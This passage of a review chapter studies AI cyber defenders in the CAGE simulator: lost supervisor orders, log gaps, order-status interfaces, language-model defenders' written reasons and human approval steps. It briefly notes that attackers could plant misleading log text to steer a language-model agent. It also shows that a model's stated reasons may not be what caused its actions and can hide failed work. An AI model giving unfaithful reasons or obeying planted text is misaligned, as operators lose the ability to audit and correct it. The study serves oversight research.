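Rice and colleagues measured the harm from lost orders using the scripted supervisor from the previous section, which sees the true state of the network and gives each agent at most one order every 32 steps. They ran it mainly against Wrecker, because a supervisor has little damage to prevent under the standard attacker. Each defender faced the same 100 episodes twice, once with a supervisor that sent orders immediately and once with one that waited until an agent was idle before looking for a host to restore.

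An order counted as carried out only if the record showed the same agent completing the same action on the same host at the exact step when it should have finished. For an order sent at step t and an action that lasts d steps, that is step t + d − 1. An earlier, looser test also counted Restores that the defender later chose by itself, which inflated the share of successful orders by four or five percentage points. An auditor of a real log could make the same mistake, because a defender that happens to choose the action the supervisor wanted looks as if it followed the order.

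| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out when sent immediately | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out when held | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Points gained per episode by holding, against Wrecker | 172.7 | 316.3 |
| 95% interval | 133.8 to 212.2 | 241.5 to 393.9 |
| Points gained per episode by holding, against the standard attacker | 25.3 | 27.6 |
| 95% interval | 15.6 to 35.2 | 21.3 to 33.8 |

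The last one percent of the held orders probably started too close to the end of an episode to finish.

H-MARL Expert missed more orders than KEEP mainly because its agents were busy 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for KEEP's. If orders arrived at random moments, H-MARL Expert's agents would carry out 47.1 percent of them and KEEP's would carry out 61.5 percent. KEEP came close to its expected rate, but H-MARL Expert fell well below its own, so its agents tended to be busy more often than usual when orders arrived. One likely reason is that the same intrusion prompts both the supervisor and the defender to act, and the order arrives just after the agent has begun its own recovery.

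Part of the gain from holding orders comes from the supervisor's failure to follow up after an order is lost. In the example above, the agent is free again at step 105, but the supervisor behaves as if its order had succeeded and sends that agent nothing more until at least step 134. A supervisor that tried again once the agent was free would lose less, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing an order from the effect of not following up. The one-point penalty for every Restore ordered accounts for only 11.8 of the 172.7 points on KEEP and 20.9 of the 316.3 on H-MARL Expert.

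Against the standard attacker, the charge accounts for a larger share of the gain, 11.9 of 25.3 points on KEEP and 20.6 of 27.6 on H-MARL Expert. The remaining 7 points for H-MARL Expert barely exceed the possible error in the count of Restores. Even so, whether a supervisor with perfect information appears to make H-MARL Expert worse depends on how its orders are delivered. With immediate orders, the defender scored 24.3 points worse than it did with no supervisor (interval 14.3 to 33.5 points worse). With held orders, it scored 3.3 points better, which could be chance.

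### Conclusions that changed

Rice and colleagues put a number on directability, CSET's term for operators' ability to redirect a defender, by asking how much of the extra damage from Wrecker the supervisor could recover:

share recovered = (W′ − W) / (N − W)

W is the defender's score against Wrecker without a supervisor, W′ is its score against Wrecker with one, and N is its score against the standard attacker without one. With no supervisor, H-MARL Expert scored 706.33 points lower against Wrecker than against the standard attacker. Adding a supervisor whose orders took effect immediately recovered 98.54 of those points, or 14.0 percent.

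| Share of the added loss recovered | Immediate orders | Held orders |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 48.7% (43.7 to 53.4) | 67.3% (63.7 to 70.6) |
| H-MARL Expert | 14.0% (1.6 to 24.9) | 58.7% (51.6 to 64.5) |

Rice and colleagues first concluded that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct because of its hierarchical design. With held orders, most of the difference between it and KEEP disappeared. The intervals overlap slightly, but Rice and colleagues did not test whether the remaining nine-point difference is real. A second measure is how much of the distance to the score of the rule with perfect information the supervisor closed. With held orders, the supervisor closed 74.3 percent of it for KEEP and 73.0 percent for H-MARL Expert, compared with 53.8 and 17.4 percent with immediate orders.

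Because of this mistake, an organisation comparing products might have rejected H-MARL Expert, the more readable of the two defenders, as unresponsive to its operators. The main problem was that its agents were often busy and the supervisor was not told.

A second apparent conclusion was that a supervisor should ration its orders. Rice and colleagues gave KEEP a supervisor that orders the same Restores but does not intervene when KEEP is already restoring or cleaning a compromised host. One version sent orders in a burst, as fast as it found targets, up to 77 per episode. The other waited at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent and sent 52.7 per episode on average. When orders were delivered immediately, the burst version gained 3.1 points per order and the spaced version gained 8.3.

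However, the agents had carried out only 14.6 of the 77 orders in the burst, compared with 30.1 of the 52.7 in the spread, and each lost Restore also reduced the score by a point. When orders were held until agents were idle, the agents carried out 70.6 of 71 orders from the version without a minimum gap. That version then beat the spread by 162.9 points per episode (interval 137.9 to 189.4) and scored better in 96 of the 100 episodes. Each order that ran was worth about the same in both versions, 11.2 points without the gap and 13.3 with it. The held version is no longer a true burst, since it has to wait for idle agents, but the case for rationing orders had relied on a comparison in which most of the burst's orders were not carried out.

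Lost orders also exaggerated the apparent harm from decoys. With immediate orders, R4tn, the rule that places the most decoys, trailed R2, which places none, by 243.6 points. Placing decoys kept R4tn's agents busy, so they carried out only 26.4 of the supervisor's 58.9 orders per episode, compared with 39.3 of 55.9 for R2. R4tn also lost many of its own orders, and only 204 of the 773 decoys it requested per episode were placed. With held delivery for both the supervisor and the defender, the gap shrank to 40.7 points. The interval, 13.2 to 68.6, excludes zero, but R4tn still beat R2 in 41 of the 100 episodes, so the evidence against decoys is weak.

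### A supervisor who sees only alerts

All these supervisors are given the location of every intruder, which no human operator would have. Rice and colleagues also ran a supervisor that works from alerts. It flags any host named in an alert and orders a Restore on the host that has been flagged longest. Against Wrecker, it had about a third of the defended hosts flagged at any moment, and only 28 percent of those held an intruder.

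With up to 77 immediate orders per episode, this supervisor raised KEEP's score from −1,115.65 to −1,080.73, but two runs of KEEP with no supervisor can differ by more than that. With the same kind of supervisor given access to the true state, KEEP scored −874.27. Against the standard attacker, the supervisor with alerts lowered KEEP's score by about 75 points, and the penalty for its Restores could account for the entire drop.

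The alert-based supervisor was not tested with held orders, so the benefit of better delivery to an operator with realistic information is unknown. A human analyst would also behave differently from any of these programs, needing time to read alerts and sending far fewer orders. But the analyst might notice that host B still showed signs of an intruder and order the Restore again, instead of waiting 32 steps. Rice and colleagues leave experiments with human supervisors to later work.

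### What the log leaves out

The challenge's evaluation program records the actions that agents executed, but not what they were asked to do. A recorded "Sleep" can mean that an agent chose to do nothing, that it was still working on an earlier action, or that it was still working and the simulator discarded an order.

Rice and colleagues showed how much can be missing from a record of executed actions by switching off the busy check in H-MARL Expert. Its agents were busy for about 1,308 agent-steps per episode (one agent-step is one agent during one step), and on 1,289 of those they now sent an action other than Sleep, including 146 Restores. The simulator discarded all of these actions. The executed actions stayed identical, step for step, in all 100 episodes, but the score fell by 146 points. An auditor who had only the executed actions would have seen two defenders behaving identically,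 with no explanation for the difference in score.

A log of requests, by contrast, would include actions that never took place. For the rule at the start of this section, it would list 402 Restores per episode, more than five times as many as were executed. Suppose that in a real incident a supervisor ordered a payroll server restored and the order was not carried out. An investigator who had only the requests might conclude that the server was restored, and one who had only the executed actions might conclude that nobody tried to restore it. To discover that the order was not carried out, an investigator would need both logs and a way to match their entries.

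Rice and colleagues therefore ask anyone who publishes action counts for this simulator to state whether they counted requests or executed actions. They also propose three changes to the simulator. It should return an error when it rejects a directive to a busy agent, include the busy flag in the documented observation, and penalize only the Restores it accepts.

### What an intervention interface has to report

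Rice and colleagues tested a queue for orders to busy agents, which fits an operator's expectation that the system will remember a click. The supervisor could decide while an agent was busy, and the queue kept the supervisor's first order and delivered it at the agent's next idle step. Against Wrecker, KEEP scored 1.2 points worse with the queue than with held orders, a difference indistinguishable from zero. H-MARL Expert scored 29.9 points worse (interval 7.2 to 53.4), a small loss beside the 316.3 points that holding had gained. The order may have been slightly out of date by the time the agent was free. In the simulator the wait is at most a few steps, but reinstalling a real server can take much longer, so an operator needs to see which orders are still waiting and be able to withdraw them.

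The failures in these experiments suggest five statuses that an interface should report for each order:

| Status | Meaning | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The supervisor sent this order for this host at this time | The record showed only "Sleep" |
| Accepted | The agent will carry out the order, now or when it is free | The supervisor stayed silent for 32 steps after a lost order |
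| Running | The agent has started this action | "In progress" for one host could pass for progress on another |
| Completed | The action has finished, with its result | The defender's own later Restore could pass for the supervisor's |
| Refused | The agent will not carry out the order, for a stated reason | The supervisor had no prompt to try again |

Each status must include its order's identifier, or the supervisor cannot tell two Restores apart. OpenC2, the command language introduced earlier, already has most of this. OASIS's version 2.0 draft requires the recipient to copy the request's identifier into every response. Code 102 means the recipient has accepted the command but not completed it, 200 means the command succeeded, 403 means the recipient refuses to authorise it, and 503 means the recipient is temporarily unable to perform it. OpenC2 also has a "cancel" action, which the simulator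 lacks.

Code 102 doesn't distinguish waiting commands from running ones. Under the draft, recipients only "should" send most of these responses, so a product could comply and still leave an operator without a command's status. Commercial software can keep a fuller record than the simulator does. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type*, for example, includes who requested an action, a comment, and a status such as "Pending", "InProgress" or "Failed".

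Spacecraft controllers have dealt with a harder version of this problem, because they cannot inspect the machine in person. The operating standard from ECSS (2025), a European space standards body, requires that people on the ground can verify that every command was accepted, routed and executed. They may switch off reports of success, but the spacecraft must always notify them when a command fails. It must have room to queue commands that it cannot process immediately, and its routine data must show when conditions allow a command that depends on its current configuration. A busy flag would similarly show a supervisor when a cyber defender can take an order.

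Each command must also identify its source, so that anyone reading the log can tell the ground's orders from those of the onboard software. The spacecraft needs a way to avoid or recover from conflicts between the two. If a command's effect is already in place, ECSS requires the spacecraft to acknowledge the command as a success. Under the same rule, a supervisor who ordered an isolation that the defender had just carried out would get a confirmation.

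## Language-model defenders: actions with written reasons

An order's status shows whether an action ran, but not why the defender chose it. KEEP and the other trained defenders output only an action. A language model can also write a reason for each action, which would fill a large gap in the record if the reason is true.

### Turning the network into text

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) replace trained agents with language models in CAGE Challenge 4. The simulator produces lists of numbers, so a program translates each agent's observation into a short text. The text gives the agent's name, the mission phase, the last action and its status, messages from the other agents, and any suspicious activity. Each message has eight bits, which show where the sender has detected malicious activity, how badly an intruder has compromised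 the sender's area, and whether the sender is busy.

A fixed prompt comes before this text at every step. The prompt gives the model the role of a cybersecurity expert defending a network, defines each permitted action and adds example answers. It doesn't mention a game or a reward. The model replies with an action and a reason in JSON, a structured text format. If the program cannot parse the reply, the agent sleeps for that step.

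The definitions proved necessary because, when the prompt didn't define Remove, the model took it to mean disconnecting the host, but in the simulator Remove ends malicious processes. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) describes a test in which models had to choose among eight actions, including Restore, Isolate and Remove, without definitions, so that the test would measure what they had learned in pretraining. A wrong answer on such a test may only mean that the model and the simulator define Remove differently.

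The wording of the observation also affects performance. In *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026) ran six language models on CAGE Challenge 2 in episodes of 30 steps. With the simulator's raw output, a Llama model scored −214.7, hardly better than the −218.65 for doing nothing. Its score rose to −51.4 when they added a summary, written by an ordinary program, that listed only the hosts whose condition had changed and the actions already taken on each.

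### Scores against trained defenders

Castro and colleagues ran two episodes of 500 steps for each setting. Across several attackers, a team of five GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 and a team of five KEEP agents averaged −493. They had retrained KEEP to use the eight-bit messages, so its score is not comparable with the −193 reported earlier. The language-model team also took about 104 times as long to run. Against an attacker that concentrates on critical services, the language-model team scored worse than no defender. Castro and colleagues attribute this to a reward that measures availability better than security, but with only two episodes the result could also be due to chance.

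They also tested teams with one language-model agent and four KEEP agents. OpenAI's o3-mini scored best in that role and was the slowest. DeepSeek-V3 scored worst.

Prompt style had a large effect that differed by model. In early tests, switching from a plain task description to a prompt with a role and examples raised o1-mini's score from −3,891 to −3,022 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from −2,888 to −3,810. Castro and colleagues used the role and examples for every model, so they compared GPT-4o-mini with KEEP using the prompt style that had given it its lowest score.

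Larger models have since done much better in a different simulator. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, split the defender in two. Every five steps a planner picks a subnet, and at every step an executor chooses to deploy a decoy, isolate a host or do nothing. Either part can be a network trained with PPO or a language model that has had no training for the task. These are results on a network of 1,010 hosts:

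| Planner | Executor | Steps in which the attacker took over another host | Steps in which the attacker disrupted its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Trained network | 17.95% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained network | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.00% | 14.10% |

Without any change, the 70-billion-parameter model did almost as well on networks of 15 and 100 hosts, while the researchers trained new PPO models for each network size. A second 70-billion-parameter model, specialised in cybersecurity, did well on the smallest network but let the attacker disrupt its target in 11.6 percent of steps on the largest. The low scores from 2025 therefore reflect particular models and prompts, not a limit of language models in general.

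Doppalapudi and colleagues report only measures of the attacker's actions. A defender can stop an intruder from spreading by isolating hosts freely, which disrupts the people who use them, but none of the measures counts how many hosts the defender isolated. The simulator's reward penalises needless isolation, but the results don't include the reward. Each result comes from 20 episodes with a single random seed.

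### An action's description changes what the defender does

Castro and colleagues compared the actions of an o3-mini agent and a KEEP agent over one episode each. The KEEP agent relied on Monitor, Sleep and Remove, and seemed to keep Restore as a last resort. The o3-mini agent mostly placed decoys and analysed hosts. It used Remove or blocked traffic when other agents reported a possible compromise, and it avoided Restore.

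Castro and colleagues suspect that their prompt caused this. Its definitions of Restore and of blocking traffic described how these actions could disrupt service to users, which may have led the model to avoid them. They did not test this by changing the wording.

Such an effect is impossible in a defender like KEEP. Its neural network picks from coded actions, and if someone renamed Restore "Action 7" on the operator's screen, KEEP would choose it just as often. Its policy is π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. A language model's policy is

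π(a | o, D)

where D is the text that describes the task and the actions. Changing D can produce a different defender even if the network, the observations and the permitted actions stay the same.

Operators need an action's definition to include its side effects, but a language model that reads "Restore interrupts the host's users" may treat the sentence as a penalty of unknown size. A designer can't adjust that penalty directly, as they could by halving the simulator's penalty for Restore. A definition that describes the disruption but not the damage an intruder does if left alone also covers only one side of the first section's condition, p × L > C.

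Leaving out the side effects wouldn't make the definition neutral, because the model would then rely on its own interpretation of the action, as it did with Remove. A security team that rewrites its definitions to make them clearer for staff should therefore test the defender again before using it. The team can do this by running the same episodes with several wordings of Restore and counting how often the defender chooses that action.

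Leaving an action out of the prompt can matter as much as its wording. Castro and colleagues omitted Sleep in order to keep the agent active. They then took the 499 pairs of actions and reasons from one o3-mini episode and used a program to group them by the similarity of the reasons:

| Pairs | Situation in the reason | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | Nothing suspicious | Decoy or Analyse, as a precaution |
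| 103 | Repeated minor alerts, or a warning from another agent | Analyse, or Remove as a precaution |
| 93 | An earlier Decoy or Analyse failed | Analyse, to find out why |
| 101 | An earlier action is still in progress | Analyse, to check that the decoy is in place |

In the last group, the model had information that an action was in progress but issued another anyway. Many of these 101 orders probably never ran, since the simulator discards orders to busy agents. The prompt offered no way to wait, and Castro and colleagues suggest defining Sleep and explaining when to use it. Although 194 of the 499 pairs (39 percent) concerned the model's own failed or unfinished actions, an analyst reading only the reasons would see a careful defender checking its work.

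### A language model that advises only during training

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez and colleagues train a defender with help from a language model, which they later discard. The defender learns with PPO and can use all 145 actions of CAGE Challenge 2. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, can recommend only Analyse, Remove or Restore for a named host.

A program sorts the hosts into compromised, newly compromised and clean. At regular intervals in training, the language model receives up to 20 recent cases in which the intruder had just spread, and recommends an action for the hosts concerned. If the defender's own choice matches the advice for a newly compromised host, the training program raises the reward slightly:

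r̃ = r + 0.01 × w

The weight w is 1 for the recommended action and between 0.15 and 0.5 for related ones. Bad advice can therefore add at most 0.01 to any one reward, and it can never replace the defender's choice. These are the average scores at the end of training:

| Simulator and attacker | PPO alone | PPO with advice |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 1, B-line | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE Challenge 1, Meander | −27.7 | −9.7 |
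| CAGE Challenge 2, B-line | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE Challenge 2, Meander | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice helped more early on. A third of the way through training on Challenge 2, the advised defender scored −61.3 against B-line and −98.8 against Meander, compared with −89.7 and −139.9 for PPO alone.

This design avoids much of the disadvantage of a short action list. The adviser for Challenge 2 cannot recommend a decoy, the action that had protected that network best, but the defender can still learn to use decoys by itself. It is less certain how much the language model contributed to the improvement. If its latest advice doesn't cover a newly compromised host, the program gives Restore the full bonus on that host. Some of the gain may come from this fixed rule, which Martinez and colleagues did not test without the language model.

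Operators gain speed from this arrangement, since no language model runs during an incident, but they get no written reasons.

### A report that must fit a manifest

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) keeps the language model in operation but doesn't let it act directly. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the permitted actions, the fields a report must contain, and limits on how much data the agent may retrieve. A prompt explains how to investigate, and a context file holds facts about the local network, such as which subnets to trust.

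When a sensor raises an alert, the model searches the network's logs and writes a report. Ordinary code then checks that the report has all the required fields in the right format and that the manifest permits the requested action. The design also includes a check that the target appears in the logs the model retrieved, but Barbieri and colleagues applied it only after each test run, so a block on an invented address could have gone through. In the tests, every block hit the attacker's server.

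The tests used an attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware behind the Colonial Pipeline incident. One agent looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. Both could request only one action, a network block. Each of three models ran six times:

| Model | Attack blocked | Malformed report, rejected | Valid report, no action |
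|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All 18 runs | 13 | 4 | 1 |

The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt. In those 13 runs, the attacker held one host and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven hosts and took four files.

In four of the five failures, therefore, the model's answer was in the wrong form. GPT-4o-mini wrote an analysis in prose each time but never filled in a report. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The software accepts a report only in the final answer, because later evidence may have overturned an earlier one. The rule is sound, but here it let the attack succeed. Bogdanov and colleagues' program instead returns the parsing error to the model and allows up to three more attempts, which might have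 prevented some of these failures.

The required fields also make a report easier to check. In one run, GPT-5.2 found two connections from a web server to the same outside address. One went to port 9200 and belonged to the monitoring system. The other went to port 8888 and came from a process named splunkd that was contacting the attacker. The report named the second connection, and the software blocked only that one. An analyst can look up the process and the port in the logs without trusting the model's account of its reasoning.

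Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plant misleading text in the logs. The manifest also limits the harm this can do, because a misled model can still request only the listed actions, although it could block the wrong server. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes unconstrained actions by language models as a significant operational risk. Its system uses fixed rules for known attack patterns and a language model for threats the rules don't cover.

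All 18 runs contained an attack, so they provide no estimate of how often the agents would block legitimate traffic. Barbieri and colleagues also did not test the same models without the manifest, so the results show where each run failed but not whether the manifest led to better decisions.

### Incident reports checked against evidence

Language models can also write the account of an incident after another program has chosen the response. But according to *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), Kramer and colleagues found in 2025 that fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual mistakes.

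In Phan and colleagues' system, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the action. A separate explanation module then selects the system activity and the moments that appear to have mattered, and supplies a rationale for the action. The language model turns this material into a report. Finally, a program splits the report into single claims and looks for each one in the evidence:

F = supported claims / all claims

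If F is below 0.8, the language model must rewrite the report. In the paper's example, an attacker steals credentials from a workstation and uses them to reach a database server. The system estimates a 78 percent probability that the attacker is moving between machines, and isolates the workstation. The report scores 0.83 and passes. At that score, about one claim in six has no support, and the formula gives a wrong server name the same weight as an error in a minor detail.

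Phan and colleagues compared four ways of writing the reports, and examined 200 reports for errors:

| Method | Claims supported by evidence | Rate of invented events |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% |
| Language model alone | 68% | 21.4% |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 15.8% |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% |

The system clearly makes the model invent less. Asking the model to reason at greater length helped much less than giving it structured evidence and checking the result. The template copies its content from the same evidence, yet 28 percent of its claims were counted as unsupported, which suggests that the program that matches claims to evidence makes mistakes.

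DeepFaith gave the wrong rationale for an action in 7.5 percent of cases, where "wrong" means that the report did not match the explanation module's output. If the module misidentifies why the policy isolated a workstation, a report that repeats the mistake still counts as correct.

### Whether a written reason is the cause

Some of the reasons the model gave in Castro and colleagues' experiments were false. It attributed agent 3's message to agent 4, or changed the definition of an action. An analyst with the original observation can catch such errors.

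A factually true reason is harder to judge because it may not be why the model acted. Suppose a model answers "Remove, host 13" and explains that another agent reported a compromise. That report may be real, but the model may have chosen Remove because an example in the prompt used it. A check like DeepFaith's would still pass the reason because the report is in the evidence.

The order of the action and the reason also matters. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason written after the action cannot have influenced it. A reason written first becomes part of the text from which the model produces the action, but it can still leave out something that had more influence.

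Researchers could test a reason by removing the fact it cites. If f is that fact, the quantity of interest is

π(a | o, D) − π(a | o without f, D)

that is, how much less likely the action becomes when the observation no longer contains f. Suppose the model chooses Remove in 90 of 100 trials with the other agent's message and in 88 without it. The message then made almost no difference, whatever the written reason claims. A small difference doesn't prove the reason false, however, because two alerts may each be enough to trigger the action.

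The reverse test is to change something that the reasons never mention. If Castro and colleagues are right about their prompt, the wording of Restore is one cause of the model's preference for decoys. A reason such as "no suspicious activity, so deploy a decoy" leaves that cause out, even if it is true. None of the studies in this section ran either test, so they don't prove that the written reasons explain the models' choices.

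More written reasoning doesn't reliably produce better actions, either. Bogdanov and colleagues divided the defender among three language-model agents: one to assess a host, one to rank possible actions, and one to decide. When all three had to question and criticise their own answers, all six models scored worse. Devstral's score fell from −37.8 to −127.4. In one of its episodes, the ranking agent preferred Monitor to restoring a suspicious computer, on the grounds that the defender should avoid redundant interventions. That reason would have looked sound in a log, but one step later the signs of compromise were unmistakable. The defender then restored the computer, after a delay that prolonged the penalty.

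In the same system, a program copies the deciding agent's earlier justifications into its later prompts. A justification can then influence later actions even if it played no part in choosing the action it was written for, and a mistaken one may persist for several steps.

A written reason can be more useful to operators if it includes a prediction. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a responder that uses a language model to simulate the outcome of a response, then compares the simulation with what happens. If the two differ, it revises its theory of the attack and its response. On published incident logs, it recovered up to 23 percent faster than frontier language models. An analyst could make the same comparison if a defender wrote "isolating host B; alerts from host C should stop within a minute". If the alerts continued, the defender's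 theory of the attack would probably be wrong.

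## When a person is asked to approve an action

A written reason can help an operator stop a bad action only if it arrives before the action runs. Some designs therefore add an approval step, in which the defender proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it. Nobody has time to check everything a fast defender proposes, so the designer has to decide which proposals a person reviews.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes C-MADF (Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework), a defender that scores how well it can support each action. It carries out high-scoring actions by itself and refers the others to a person.

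### From security records to a map of permitted steps

C-MADF starts by learning a causal model from stored security records. The program first links every recorded quantity to every other, then deletes the link between any two that are statistically independent when certain others are held fixed. Suppose a nightly backup raises both disk activity and outgoing traffic. The two rise together, but once the program accounts for the backup, disk activity gives no further information about traffic, so the program deletes the link between them. It then uses further rules to direct the remaining links from cause to effect.

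The program combines this model with a predefined set of investigation stages, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution, to make a map of permitted steps. The map permits a step if it makes sense as the next stage of an investigation and the investigation has already covered the causes it depends on. At each stage, the program masks whichever of the defender's 18 actions aren't permitted. For example, the defender can't go from "Initial Alert" to "Threat Mitigated" without collecting evidence. If the causal model's result for a step is uncertain, the map still permits it but marks it for closer monitoring or referral.

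An operator could learn a good deal from this map, because it rules out some actions regardless of what the neural networks output. Its reliability depends on the causal model. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chance of taking a wrongly permitted step is never more than ρ, the expected number of such steps in an investigation of T steps is at most ρT. If ρ is 5 percent and an investigation has 20 steps, that is an average of at most one wrongly permitted step per investigation. The proof doesn't show that ρ is small.

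Two neural networks then choose among the permitted actions. The training program rewards the "Blue-Team" policy mainly for stopping threats, and the "Red-Team" policy for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. (A red team usually plays the attacker, but here it challenges the defence's own choices.) Each policy outputs only a value or a probability for every permitted action, and the program measures the distance between the two sets of numbers. Zhang and colleagues treat a large distance as a sign of uncertainty, though two policies with different goals can disagree even when the evidence is clear.

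### What the score measures

The program then computes an Explainability-Transparency Score:

ETS = w₁ × Clarity + w₂ × Completeness + w₃ × Confidence

The weights add up to 1, and each part lies between 0 and 1.

| Part | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The recommendation depends on few features; a simple linear formula approximates the policy well; small changes in the data don't reorder the actions |
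| Completeness | Training included many similar situations; the policy's actions vary across such situations; many different features contribute |
| Confidence | The Blue-Team policy clearly prefers its top action; its estimate of that action's value is stable; the two policies agree |

The program refers a decision to a person if the score is below a threshold or the distance between the two policies is above a separate limit. In the paper's example, a score of 0.82 is high enough for the defender to proceed alone.

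None of the score's nine components involves a human reader. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of "system-internal" reliability, not of human trust. They choose the weights so that the score predicts whether an action is correct, consistent with the causal model and stable under small changes in the data. Despite its name, the score is therefore closer to a confidence estimate than to a measure of how well an operator would understand the explanation.

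Some of the score's components also conflict. A recommendation that draws on more features is more complete but less clear, so an operator who sees a middling score can't tell which of the two qualities is lacking.

Averaging can also give actions with very different ratings the same score. With equal weights, an action with clarity 0.9, completeness 0.9 and confidence 0.3 scores 0.7, and so does one with clarity 0.3, completeness 0.8 and confidence 1.0. If the threshold were 0.65, the defender would carry out the second action without asking anyone, even though the program rated its explanation as unclear.

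Under the referral rule, people also mostly see the lowest-scoring explanations, since the defender handles the rest alone. The timing may also be a problem, because in the published procedure the program picks an action, simulates or executes it, and only then computes the score. If it has executed the action, the person who receives the referral may be deciding about an isolation that is already in place, and needs to know that.

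The referral screen is more promising than the score. It shows the action each policy prefers, the evidence for and against, and the projected drawbacks and benefits of each option. An operator could compare this information with the alerts.

### What the test on network records showed

Zhang and colleagues tested how well C-MADF labels records as attack or benign, using CICIoT2023, a public set of laboratory records from internet-connected devices. It includes normal traffic and attacks such as denial of service and reconnaissance. They compared C-MADF with three intrusion detectors: two neural networks that read records in sequence (DUGAT-LSTM and BiLSTM) and a set of decision trees (Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost). They also removed parts of C-MADF one at a time. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks, recall is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive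 rate is the share of benign cases flagged.

| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 99.7% | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 98.5% | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| BiLSTM | 98.2% | 91.5% | 9.7% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 97.9% | 90.5% | 11.2% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 90.3% | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the Red-Team policy | 96.3% | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the Blue-Team policy | 95.7% | 97.2% | 25.1% |

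The full system had by far the fewest false alarms, and removing any part made them much more common. Zhang and colleagues credit the Blue-Team policy with keeping the system sensitive to attacks, but without it (the last row) the system caught slightly more attacks and flagged many more benign cases. A sceptical policy working alone should have caught fewer attacks and flagged fewer benign cases. The two policies clearly work better together, but perhaps not because one argues for acting and the other against.

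The precision figure would not hold on an ordinary network. The published rates imply that about 85 percent of the test records were attacks. If one record in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 19 alarms per 1,000 records, about 18 of them false. Precision would drop from 99.7 percent to about 5 percent, and a person asked to approve a response to each alarm would need to refuse nearly all of the responses.

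The test involved no operators. Zhang and colleagues report that the score was higher when the causal evidence was strong and the two policies agreed, but the score is calculated partly from that agreement, so part of this result follows from the formula. They recommend that later studies measure how long operators take to decide, how often they override the system and how much effort they spend.

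*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an experiment that could serve as a template. Each participant works with an image classifier in two sessions. In one, they see its ordinary probability for each label, and in the other, they see a learned estimate of its reliability. The classifier is equally accurate in both, so any difference in how often people trust it too much or too little comes from the score they see.

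### Experiments with human participants

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested how explanations affect people who review automated security recommendations. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students with a security background, each judged 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Every alert came with a recommendation from the software, and each of four kinds of explanation appeared on four of a participant's alerts.

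| Explanation | Correct judgements | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Judgements changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

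The third kind is a counterfactual explanation, such as a statement that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. It took the most time and effort, but people made more correct judgements with it than with a written reason alone. Written reasons were the quickest to use, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The difference in accuracy between the last two rows could be due to chance.

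These figures don't show how often people correctly overrode a wrong recommendation. Rajhans calls the 23 percent of changed judgements "justified", but that figure includes any change of mind after reading the explanation, even from right to wrong. With 96 judgements for each kind of explanation, the gap between 12 and 23 percent is about ten decisions. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it compares the four kinds only with each other.

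*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a longer study, with 14 months of fieldwork in a university's working SOC. The researchers did the analysts' job and built an AI assistant for it. When the assistant presented its analysis in a form that was easy to verify, analysts overwhelmingly used its output in the reports that close a ticket, which saved them time. This is encouraging for readable output, but closing a ticket is less risky than disconnecting a server, and a high rate of adoption doesn't show how carefully the analysts checked the output.

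*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), from the research group of the cognitive scientist Cleotilde Gonzalez, introduces a game in which people defend a network taken from the CAGE simulator. The group compared the players with a model that chooses actions based on the outcomes of similar past decisions. Against two attackers, the model's decisions resembled the players'. Such a model might help designers predict what an operator would do, but the participants chose their own actions rather than deciding whether to approve proposed ones.

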